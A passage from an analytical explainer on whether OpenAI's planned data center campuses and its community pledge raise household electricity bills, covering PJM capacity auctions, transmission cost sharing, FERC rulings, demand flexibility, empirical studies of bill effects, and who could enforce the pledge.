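Demand for fuel could also raise household bills. OpenAI hasn't specified what kind of generation SB Energy will build in Milam County. If it burns natural gas, the campus will compete for gas with homes that heat with it and with power plants that supply everyone else. The campus may also need a new pipeline, and regulators would then have to decide who pays for it.

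Households also lose a possible benefit when a campus generates its own power. In the earlier example of a utility with a gigawatt of spare capacity, a campus that bought all its power from the utility saved the other customers about $91 million a year by sharing the cost of existing plants. A campus that bought only a fifth as much power would save them far less.

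## Can a data center that pays its own bill still raise other people's?

A data center can pay every charge on its bill and still raise other people's, because buyers in a regional power market pay a price that depends on everyone's demand. A tariff can't prevent this, because it sets only what the data center pays its own utility.

The best-documented case is PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale electricity market for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. OpenAI's planned campus in Pike County, Ohio, is in PJM's territory. Georgia has no such market, so the Effingham County campus will affect households mainly through Georgia Power's costs.

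### How one buyer raises the price for everyone

PJM runs markets for both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity that customers use. Capacity is a power plant's commitment to be available when demand is highest, and PJM buys it in advance at auction:

1. PJM forecasts the region's peak demand for a future year, including data centers that haven't opened yet.
2. It adds a reserve. The current target is 20% more installed capacity than peak demand.
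3. Plant owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first.
4. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted plant receives that price.
5. Utilities and other power suppliers pay according to their customers' share of demand, and pass on the cost.

Capacity prices are in dollars per megawatt-day. In a market of 100 gigawatts, or 100,000 megawatts, a rise of $10 per megawatt-day costs buyers a total of $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A one-gigawatt campus pays about 1% of that, or $3.65 million. The other buyers pay about $361 million more, although their own demand hasn't changed.

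A campus raises the price more when less unsold capacity is available at a similar price. Very little was available in July 2026, when PJM bought 138,318 of the 139,595 megawatts on offer, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

A data center company could object that any new customer raises the market price. The extra money goes to power plant owners, and a high price is supposed to attract new plants that eventually lower it.

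That is a good argument if the new plants arrive. But in July, new plants and expansions of existing ones supplied only about 525 megawatts, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought, so nearly all of the $16.4 billion will go to existing capacity. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

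### PJM's capacity prices since 2018

The table gives PJM's main auction price for each delivery year, which runs from June to May. The last column shows how much data centers added to the total, according to estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total, billions | Due to data centers, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $10.9 | No estimate |
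| 2019/20 | $100.00 | $7.0 | No estimate |
| 2020/21 | $76.53 | $7.0 | No estimate |
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 | No estimate |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 | No estimate |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 | No estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 | $9.3 (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 | $7.3 (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 | $6.5 (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 | $6.3 (38%) |

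Some areas paid more than the main price in some years, as the Baltimore area and Dominion's territory did in 2025/26. The totals overstate what customers pay at these prices, because some suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts that protect them from auction prices.

In 2025/26, when the price rose ninefold, PJM faced more demand from data centers and also began using a stricter method of crediting plants for their reliability, which reduced the capacity they could sell. According to a New Jersey state report, *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), investors are also reluctant to build plants because they don't know how much data center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules.

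### What the price cap hides

The price would have risen further without a cap, which resulted from an agreement between PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. The cap and a minimum price cover four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association. Three have taken place.

PJM estimates that without these limits the July price would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the Commonwealth Edison area of Illinois. The total would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. The simulation uses the offers sellers actually made, which might have been different without a cap.

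When the price is at the cap, another data center can't raise it, so the extra demand adds to the region's power shortage instead. In July, PJM bought 6,831 megawatts less than it needed to meet its reliability standard, its second large shortfall in a row. PJM says this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it would have to operate with smaller reserves and more risk. Households therefore face both higher prices and a less reliable grid. PJM acknowledges that the cap may also discourage some of the new plants that would end the shortage.

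### How much of the increase is due to data centers?

Monitoring Analytics estimates how much data centers add to PJM's capacity charges by removing their demand from the forecast, recalculating the auction, and subtracting the new total from the actual one. Over the last four auctions, the difference came to $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026).

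The fall in the estimates since 2025/26 doesn't show that data centers matter less, because the cap limits the actual price and therefore the difference the monitor can measure. Data centers themselves also pay part of the $29.4 billion.

However, the monitor attributed $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 to data centers that were still unbuilt at the time of its analysis, Utility Dive reported.

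The method assumes that power plant owners would have made the same offers without data centers. Some would probably have closed old plants instead, which would have pushed the price back up. The monitor partly agrees. It wrote that supply and demand might have tightened eventually, but "that trajectory was relatively slow" (quoted in RTO Insider), and the market would have had more time to respond.

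PJM has questioned the monitor's scenarios before, though not its data center estimates. Responding to earlier work on the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) complained that the monitor's previous recommendations would have raised the cost to $20.8 billion. PJM blames the later shortfall partly on data centers, but also on supply-chain problems that slow the construction of new plants.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt PJM's model for deciding how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells its energy model to clients and shares the method only with subscribers, so the estimate is hard to check. It is compatible with the monitor's estimate. If PJM's model makes capacity look scarcer than it is, each new data center will push the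 price up further, and the same dollars can appear in both.

Data centers probably account for several billion dollars a year of PJM's capacity charges, though the exact share depends on what would have happened without them.

### Sharing the cost of regional power lines

PJM's members also share the cost of large transmission lines. For each of the biggest new lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its zones (each roughly one utility's territory) according to their peak demand. It assigns the other half to the zones whose customers use the line most. Customers within a zone then pay according to their share of the zone's peak demand.

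Suppose a transmission line costs $100 million a year in a region with 100 gigawatts of demand. Half of that cost is split across the region by demand, so a one-gigawatt campus pays 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. If the campus's own zone, with 10 gigawatts of demand, owes all of the other half, the campus pays a tenth of that, or $5 million. In total, the campus pays $5.5 million and everyone else pays $94.5 million.

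The campus has then paid its transmission bill in full. But if PJM needs the line mainly because of the campus, that payment is far below the cost the campus added.

A data center with its own power plant on campus can still raise other customers' bills. CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, which covers Texas and the neighboring Southwest Power Pool, describes how registering such a plant with the grid can subject it to a process that spreads upgrade costs across all customers. Some developers avoid this by keeping the plant disconnected from the grid, but then the grid can't use its power in an emergency.

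### What federal regulators have decided

FERC's earliest decisions affecting data centers were about campuses beside power plants. These campuses can take electricity directly from the plant and use the public grid only as a backup.

In April 2025, FERC upheld its refusal to let Amazon's data center beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania grow from 300 to 480 megawatts under a special connection agreement. In December 2025, it found PJM's general rules for data centers beside power plants unjust and unreasonable because they didn't make clear what service was available or at what price. FERC ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. A data center could, for instance, reserve and pay for a fixed amount of grid power, or accept interruptible service.

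These options make it easier to charge a campus for its backup, but they don't stop it from raising market prices. If a one-gigawatt campus takes all the output of an existing nuclear plant, other customers lose a gigawatt of supply, which affects them about as much as if the campus had bought that gigawatt in the market. A newly built plant avoids this because it doesn't take supply from anyone.

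In October 2025 the energy secretary also asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the transmission system. FERC later told grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them, and they filed proposals in November 2026. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study new power plants and new large customers together in a one-year review. Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

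A joint study could show whether a campus and its power plant will be ready at the same time, but it wouldn't by itself require the campus to supply a power plant.

PJM had proposed a stronger measure, cutting power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). State commissions can set conditions for a local customer but can't control the regional price, which FERC oversees. On this ruling, FERC can't let PJM impose those conditions itself. In a law review article, Wiseman and McHale (2026) argue that the institutions responsible for dividing large loads' costs fairly aren't adapting quickly enough.

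### Bringing new power plants

The most direct way for a campus to avoid raising prices is to add as much supply as it adds demand. With PJM's 20% reserve target, a one-gigawatt campus needs about 1.2 gigawatts of ordinary power plants, and they have to open when the campus does. If the plants open three years late, other customers pay higher prices or face a larger shortage in the meantime.

If no new power plant covers the first 800 megawatts of demand in Pike County, that phase will need capacity equal to more than a tenth of PJM's latest shortfall, though PJM's forecast may already include some of that demand.

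The 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants that SB Energy plans for later phases would supply most of the power the full campus needs. But 8 gigawatts of computing with a 20% reserve requires 9.6 gigawatts, not counting power for cooling. The campus could make up the difference with batteries or by cutting its use at peak times.

OpenAI agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation when it signed the White House pledge, but press accounts of the Blueprint do not mention a request that every large campus match its own demand.

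### PJM's special procurement

PJM has also proposed buying new capacity outside its normal auction. It warns that data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, and says the plan's success depends on states protecting households from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The plan could cost households money even if it relieves the shortage. If PJM signed a long contract for a one-gigawatt plant at $500 per megawatt-day while the market price was $325, the difference would be about $64 million a year. Households would avoid that cost if the data centers that needed the plant paid it. If PJM spread it across a 100-gigawatt region, a one-gigawatt campus would pay only about $640,000 a year, and other customers would pay the rest.

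FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay. PJM then postponed the purchase, which it had planned to start on 30 September, according to Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026).

Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts under its revised plan, instead of 6,800, because utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The smaller purchase is good news if the demand cut from those forecasts was speculative, but PJM will have bought too little if it was real.

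The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, wants a more thorough separation. Its *Proposed backstop auction design V3* (2026) recommends that data centers bring their own new generation and that PJM hold a separate auction for those that don't, covering their demand and the reserves it requires. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, proposes 15-year contracts for this capacity. He told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules, companies can't keep the White House promise to protect consumers from price increases.

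With separate auctions, a forecast of 10 gigawatts of new data centers would no longer affect the capacity price households pay. Data centers would pay whatever new plants cost, and Bowring argues that they would also benefit by getting reliable service. But some of them would surely object to paying more than a factory that uses the same amount of power. FERC might take that objection seriously, since it found that PJM's curtailment plan appeared discriminatory.

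Meanwhile, the federal government is pushing for a similar result. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) urges PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure that serve them.

Press accounts of the Compact and Blueprint don't mention PJM's procurement or a separate auction. It would make sense for OpenAI to support either, since it would replace a broad promise about prices with a bill the company could pay.

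### Cutting demand at the peak

A campus can also limit its effect on prices by using less power when the grid is short of electricity. This could matter a lot because the grid has spare capacity in most hours of the year.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, gives the best-known estimate of how much constant new demand US grid regions could take without exceeding their past peaks, if the new customers cut back when necessary. It covers 22 regions that account for about 95% of US peak demand. The curtailment rate is the share of their maximum annual electricity use that the new customers give up.

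| Curtailment rate | New demand the grid could take | Equivalent hours of full shutdown per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 gigawatts | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 gigawatts | 44 |
| 1% | 126 gigawatts | 88 |

In practice, customers would make partial cuts over more hours. The average cut lasted about two hours, which a battery could cover without stopping any computers.

These numbers are an upper estimate of what is practical. The researchers didn't model transmission bottlenecks, and a grid that met a past peak may have since lost some of its power plants. At a curtailment rate of 0.5%, PJM's share was 18 gigawatts, about a quarter of the growth PJM now thinks possible by 2038.

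*Flexible Data Centers* (2025) addresses part of the transmission problem. It combined data from a utility's transmission system with hour-by-hour models of each site and the equipment it would need to be flexible, and found that flexible data centers could connect to the grid three to five years sooner. For a company short of computing power, those years may well be worth more than the cost of the batteries.

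As in Georgia, flexibility saves money only if planners count on it and buy less capacity. Customers can also sell cuts in their electricity use in the capacity auction, but PJM bought only about 7,000 megawatts of these in July, slightly less than in the previous auction, despite the high price. A campus that gives up 0.5% of its electricity still buys the rest, so it can raise energy prices during the rest of the year.

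A Duke policy brief, *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, recommends that states create a separate customer class for flexible large loads. These customers would commit to cutting their electricity use when told to, and in return could connect sooner and at lower cost.

OpenAI has said more about flexibility than about any other remedy. It told FERC that cutting peak use could reduce the need for new infrastructure. Its Grid Protectors Program uses the 1,000-megawatt arrangement in Georgia as a model, but OpenAI hasn't committed to a similar amount elsewhere.

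### Paying the people who pay more

A company could instead compensate other customers, as Anthropic has promised to do until new supply for its data centers is running, but this could be very expensive. At July's price, capacity for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $119 million a year. If the campus raises the price by $10 per megawatt-day in a 100-gigawatt market, the company would also owe the other buyers $361 million a year.

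The amount is also hard to determine. Suppose ten campuses together raise the price by $100, but supply is so tight that removing any one of them would lower it by $20. Charging each campus for a $20 increase would collect twice the actual harm, while charging each for $10 would collect the right total only if all ten companies took part. When the price is at PJM's cap with or without a campus, calculating the effect of removing it gives zero, although the campus has made the shortage worse.

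The money would also have to reach the customers whose bills rose. A household in New Jersey can pay more because of a campus in Ohio, but the campus's utility cannot credit that household's bill. PJM could pass the money to suppliers across the region, and state commissions would then need to make sure customers received it. A household with a fixed-price contract might not have paid anything extra yet.

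The table compares these remedies with what OpenAI has promised in the Compact and asked of governments in the Blueprint, as far as press accounts describe them.

| Remedy | Compact | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| New power plants | Only if "infrastructure" includes them | Tax incentives for clean electricity |
| Special procurement or separate auction | No promise reported | No request reported |
| Flexible load | No promise reported, but a separate OpenAI program covers it | Easier connections for flexible campuses |
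| Compensation for higher prices | No promise reported | No request reported |

The financial assurances that the Blueprint asks state commissions to require could also hold down market prices. If utilities counted only projects that had provided these assurances, developers' speculative requests would no longer inflate PJM's forecasts. Since the monitor attributes most of the recent price effect to data centers that don't exist yet, this could save households more than some of the remedies aimed directly at prices.

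## Have data centers raised household electricity bills so far?

Data centers have probably raised household bills in the PJM region since mid-2025, but they seem to explain only a small part of the national increase since 2019. In studies of earlier years, estimates of the national effect range from a decrease of several percent to an increase of about 2%.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centers a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity", while many midterm ads claimed that they raise it (McDonald 2026, *Data Centers and Electricity Prices*).

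In 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 people in the United States what a new data center nearby would do to the price of electricity, and over two-thirds predicted an increase, according to Fortune China (2026). The question was about a future data center, so it doesn't show how many people blame data centers for their current bills. But many seem to suspect a connection. Google searches for electricity prices reached a record in March 2026, and more than one in ten also mentioned AI, according to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026).

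### Why have bills gone up?

Residential electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, according to Utility Dive's report on an update by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL). Much of this increase was general inflation. After adjusting for inflation, the average price across all customers was 3% higher than in 2019.

The increase has sped up, however. Residential rates rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don’t raise rates. Does it matter?* In July 2026, residential rates averaged 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 4.9% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

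Data centers are one of many possible causes of higher household electricity bills. Rhodium Group, a research firm, lists volatile natural gas prices, rising spending on power lines, general inflation, storm repairs, wildfire prevention and policy changes. A Columbia University review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, attributes the 2025 jump in prices to a range of regional factors rather than to growing demand alone.

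Comparing electricity prices between states with many data centers and states with few can be misleading. California's average price rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, although the state added relatively few data centers for its size. In Virginia, data centers use more than a fifth of the electricity, but prices rose at close to the average rate.

LBNL researchers found in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, though E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that PJM was an exception. The general pattern doesn't prove that new demand lowers prices. Low prices may cause demand to grow, because developers prefer places with cheap power and high prices can drive factories away. To isolate the effect of data centers, researchers have to estimate what prices would have been without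 them.

### Studies of what households pay

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses a 1947 map of planned interstate highways to predict each state's data center capacity. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often run along interstates, so states with more planned highway miles tend to have more data centers for a reason that has little to do with electricity prices. The paper then compares household electricity prices in states with more predicted capacity to those in other states in their region, adjusting for population and the size of the economy. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI.

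They estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 12.1%. Their coefficient applies to the logarithm of capacity, so it strictly implies a fall of about 2.4% for a doubling. They attribute the fall to data centers spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales, and to new power plants often being cheaper than the average existing plant.

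The paper also calculates that data centers lowered the average household's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. But its estimate for those years alone is half as large as the one used in that calculation, and would give a reduction of slightly less than 3%.

The highway method can only explain differences between states, because the 1947 plan never changes, and states with many miles of highway may have cheap electricity for reasons unrelated to data centers. When Watten and colleagues instead compared each state with its own past, without using the highways, the decrease almost disappeared. That comparison is also flawed, because developers choose where to build. Still, the study is better evidence against a large increase before 2025 than for a decrease.

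By contrast, *Who Pays for Growth?*, a 2026 MIT working paper by Meeks, Pless and colleagues, estimates that a data center's arrival raised average electricity prices by 2.7% and residential prices by 2.1%. The researchers matched the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 with individual utilities' prices and investments. The average increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, while EconoTimes reports that there was none at cooperatives.

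The MIT researchers also found that utilities' investment and rate bases grew, as one would expect if utilities were building equipment for data centers and charging all customers for it. Prices rose less where the new demand made fuller use of the system.

One reason the two studies disagree is that a state average can understate an increase at one utility. If a state has two utilities of equal size and a data center raises prices by 4% at one of them, the state average rises by only 2%. But averaging can't turn an increase into a decrease, so this explains only part of the difference.

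Part of the gap may also come from which customers each study includes. Watten and colleagues left out customers who buy power and delivery from separate companies, as many Ohio households do. Meeks and colleagues found larger price increases in states with that kind of market. But the excluded customers account for only about 7% of residential sales, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

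Comparing utilities could also overstate how much data centers add to costs if they tend to arrive where utilities are already spending heavily on growth. Neither study settles whether data centers have raised household bills so far.

A third study covers more recent years, from 2020 to 2025. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them. They estimate that new data centers raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026). The monthly bill for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours rose by roughly $42, and data centers account for $1.70 of that, or about 4%.

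On these figures, industrial customers fared worse than households, although most of the public debate is about households. Data centers raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15% of the total increase.

The researchers found no discernible price increase from data centers owned by large technology companies. The increases came from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. This could be a problem for OpenAI, because most of its announced sites belong to partners. But a typical colocation center is far smaller than a gigawatt campus built for one tenant, so the result may not apply to OpenAI's sites. Nordqvist also reports Harvard's disclosure that Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026 and that the researchers received no research funding from the companies they discuss.

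### Studies of smaller areas

A local study can follow bills more closely but may miss costs shared across the area. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, compared household bills in areas with and without data centers. At the utility level, one estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month and another was a decrease of $2, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

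The researchers also tested whether a data center raised bills in other ZIP codes with the same utility, which should happen if the utility spreads its costs across all customers. They found no sign that it did. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) gives their overall answer as "mostly not yet".

However, New Jersey belongs to PJM, so data centers in other states can raise bills throughout New Jersey, and comparing one part of the state with another won't show that effect. The study is therefore fairly good evidence about local costs but weak evidence about the regional market.

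Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech compared US counties before and after their first data center arrived. They found a small average increase in retail rates across a subset of counties, according to E3. In a table of studies from its review, reposted by the river conservation group WWALS (2026), E3 calls this early evidence that data centers "may" push prices up in some places.

The table below compares the main estimates for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which would pay about $183 at the July 2026 average price. The New Jersey figures are the researchers' own estimates per household.

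| Study | Area and years | Result for households | Effect on monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015 to 2024 | Slightly under 3% to 6% lower, for growth since 2019 | $5 to $11 less |
| Meeks and colleagues | US utilities, 2010 to 2024 | 2.1% higher | About $4 more |
| Harvard and Penn | 42 utilities, 2020 to 2025 | 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour higher | $1.70 more |
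| New Jersey State Policy Lab | New Jersey utilities | No significant effect | $0.35 more to $2 less |

All of these effects are small compared with the increase in bills since 2019. But they are averages, and a household whose utility has just built a power plant for a data center could pay much more.

### Wholesale prices have risen more clearly

Studies of wholesale markets more consistently find that data centers raise prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models those markets and estimates that by 2025 data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationwide and 15% in Northern Virginia, EconoTimes reports. Roughly half of the extra money goes to power plants that would have run anyway. For the economy as a whole, that half is a transfer from buyers to plant owners, but households still have to pay it.

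Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, so a higher wholesale price doesn't raise the bill by the same percentage. Suppose a household pays 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 8 cents for wholesale power and 10 cents for lines and other fixed costs. If data centers raise the wholesale price by 6.9%, the household pays 0.55 cents more. If they also increase the utility's sales by 5% and pay the same amount per kilowatt-hour toward fixed costs as everyone else, the household pays 0.48 cents less for those costs. The net increase is less than a tenth of a cent. A study of wholesale prices could therefore find a clear increase in the same place and year that a study of bills found almost none.

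Prices also vary within a wholesale market, which sets a separate price at each node, a point where power enters or leaves the grid. Part of that price is congestion costs, which arise when a line is full and the operator has to use a more expensive plant on the other side. In California, the arrival of a data center raised congestion costs at nearby nodes by $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour, according to Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers*. The part of the price common to the whole system didn't differ. A utility averages its costs over hundreds of nodes, so an increase at one node barely affects a household's rate.

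A region-wide increase is easier to see despite this averaging. PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in June 2025, and its market monitor attributes nearly half of the capacity charges since then to data centers. Rhodium Group also attributes higher prices in PJM to planned data centers. The EPRI and MIT studies both end in 2024, when PJM's capacity price was at its lowest in years. Even if they are correct for the periods they cover, they may not reflect what an Ohio household pays now.

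### Who paid for the new lines?

Some researchers add up the cost of equipment and ask who paid for it, instead of estimating prices. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four major US grids, using data on about 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. They estimate that data center growth caused $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Data centers paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, and residents paid most of the rest. Lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*.

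The 38% figure doesn't measure how much bills rose. If the $8.25 billion was invested in lines and substations, customers will repay it over decades. With a 10% return and repayment over 40 years, the $5.13 billion that data centers didn't cover would add about $640 million to bills in the first year.

It also leaves out what data centers pay toward the rest of the system. Suppose upgrades for data centers cost $100 million a year, and data centers pay $38 million of that, leaving $62 million for other customers. If data centers also pay $70 million a year toward plants and lines that already existed, other customers pay $8 million less in total than they would without the data centers, even though the data centers underpaid for the new equipment.

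The same caution applies to a 2025 count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. It found more than $4 billion in costs to connect data centers in seven PJM states, according to the E3 table that WWALS reposted. Such costs are a good reason to change the rules even if bills fell for other reasons.

Harvard ELI argues that utilities can also shift costs when they compete with other regions for technology companies' business, by offering a discount and recovering the money from other customers. Its evidence is contracts and commission proceedings, not measured bills. The argument is in some tension with the Harvard and Penn result, because large technology companies are the customers most able to negotiate a discount, and their data centers had no discernible effect on prices. But that result is an average over 42 utilities, so it could miss a few contracts that did shift costs.

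Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers. Its legislative audit commission studied their costs in 2024 and concluded that the rates then in effect "appropriately allocate costs to the customers responsible for incurring them, including data centers", as quoted in E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*. This seems to conflict with the later study in Dominion's rate case, which found low contributions from the largest users, but the two studies may have used different methods.

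### Past years and coming years

The Virginia report also warned that growing demand "will likely increase system costs for all customers", because utilities would need new infrastructure and might have to import more expensive power. So even if a utility divided its costs fairly in 2024, it could still charge all customers more in later years.

Watten and colleagues similarly warn that shortages of new supply, or building for data centers that never arrive, could turn the decrease they found into an increase. New supply has become more expensive. Gas turbines are on back order, transformers are scarce, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and federal action has stalled wind and solar projects.

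In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled how 371 announced data center projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, could affect household electricity costs. In one representative case, costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and transmission charges caused the rest.

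In the same model, the size of the increase depended on policy. It fell to 0.92 cents if developers could build new gas plants near the data centers. It rose to 1.87 cents if data centers didn't share the cost of transmission, because households had to pay for more of the lines.

This projection assumes that the announced projects get built. AEP Ohio's queue shrank by more than four-fifths once developers had to commit money, so the actual increase in Texas could be much smaller. But even half the projected increase would be several times the Harvard and Penn estimate for 2020 to 2025.

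Goldman Sachs projected that building AI infrastructure would raise electricity costs by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and another 3% by 2028, according to Fortune China. Robin Millican, one of the Columbia researchers, wrote that lower prices are "not automatic" and depend on supply, cost allocation and tariff design, according to Latitude Media. In *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, the environmental group NRDC accepts that data centers are raising wholesale prices today but argues that regulators can design data center tariffs that push other customers' rates down.

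### Has anyone measured what the new tariffs do to bills?

None of these studies compares household bills before and after a large-load tariff took effect. E3 (2026) notes that existing analyses often don't quantify how new tariff protections divide costs and manage risk. EconoTimes points out that the companies' pledges also lack before-and-after figures for household bills.

It is early for such a study because AEP Ohio's tariff is less than two years old, Dominion's new rate class hasn't started, and household rates may not change until the next rate case.

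A before-and-after comparison could also give the wrong answer. AEP Ohio's tariff took effect a month after PJM's capacity price jumped, so bills rose, but not because of the tariff. A better study would compare AEP Ohio with a similar utility that also buys power through PJM but has no such tariff. If bills rose by $20 a month at AEP Ohio and by $23 at the other utility, the tariff might have saved households $3 a month. The study would still have to rule out other explanations for the difference, such as a storm in the other utility's territory.

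To do this well, they would need:

- household prices and bills for several years before and after the tariff, with riders and rate cases dated
- each large data center's reserved power and actual use, and whether it signed before the tariff took effect
- what data centers paid, and what the utility spent to serve them
- fuel, storm and wholesale power costs as separate items
- the same information for comparable utilities without a tariff

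The EIA publishes household electricity prices for each utility, but data center contracts are much harder to get. In Georgia and Michigan, the payment terms are largely secret, so outside researchers couldn't tell whether a low household bill came from a good contract or a mild winter. The contracts matter especially in Ohio, where about two-thirds of the data center capacity under contract in February was exempt from the new rules.

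Commissions approved 29 tariffs in 2025 alone, so researchers will soon have many starting dates to compare. But commissions tend to adopt tariffs where data centers are growing fastest and bills might have risen anyway, and researchers will have to account for this.

Average bills will also be a poor measure of how well a tariff protects households if a data center fails. Exit fees and security deposits work like insurance, so households with and without that protection can pay about the same in years when no data center fails. A study in 2028 could find that tariffs had no effect on bills only because no large customer had left yet.

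## Who could enforce the pledge, and how could it be checked?

Probably nobody could use the National Community Compact in court to make OpenAI pay for a substation. Courts and regulators can enforce utility contracts, tariffs, tax deals and statutes, but at any given campus these may require more or less than the Compact does. To check whether OpenAI has kept the pledge, people would also need figures that it hasn't promised to publish.

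### Is the Compact a contract?

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something, but OpenAI addressed the Compact to the public at large and received nothing in return. The wording is firm for a corporate statement, at least in the passage reprinted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026), where OpenAI writes that it "will" pay, not that it aims to. But a judge would have to decide whether "the infrastructure needed to serve us" includes a power plant, and whether "full cost" means embedded or incremental cost. Courts are reluctant to enforce a promise when they would have to supply its main terms.

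Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise under a rule called promissory estoppel. Someone must have relied on the promise in a way the company should have expected, and it must be unjust to let the company break it. If a county spent $30 million on roads for a campus because OpenAI had promised to pay for the power lines, the county might have an argument, but a household that just kept paying its electricity bill would not.

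OpenAI writes that residents should have "a way to hold developers accountable for delivering on their commitments". The commitments that Slashdot reprints include a local contact and a yearly public report, but no penalty, arbitrator or right to sue. Without waiting for legislation, OpenAI could sign a local compact that lets the county or the state's consumer advocate sue it over its electricity promises.

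Without such a clause, these are the bodies that might compel payment:

| Who | What they can do | Against whom | Who can start a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility commission | Set rates, contract terms and security, and refuse to let a utility recover a cost | The utility | The utility, the consumer advocate and, in most states, any customer who files a complaint |
| Utility | Sue for unpaid bills, draw on security, cut off power | Its own customer | Only the utility |
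| City or county | Withhold permits, take back tax breaks, sue under an agreement | Whoever signed the agreement or applied for the permit | The local government |
| State attorney general | Seek an injunction, penalties and often refunds for deception | The company that made the statement | The attorney general |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Order a company to stop deceiving people, and seek penalties if it disobeys | The company that made the statement | The FTC |
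| Investors | Sue for their own losses | OpenAI and its executives | People who bought shares |

### Utility commissions and the filed rate

A commission can't fine OpenAI for breaking the Compact, because it regulates the utility and OpenAI is only a customer. But it can refuse to let the utility charge other customers for money that it should have collected from a data center. This may be the commission's most useful power, because only the utility can sue the data center or cut off its electricity, and it has little reason to fight a very large customer unless its shareholders, rather than households, will cover the loss.

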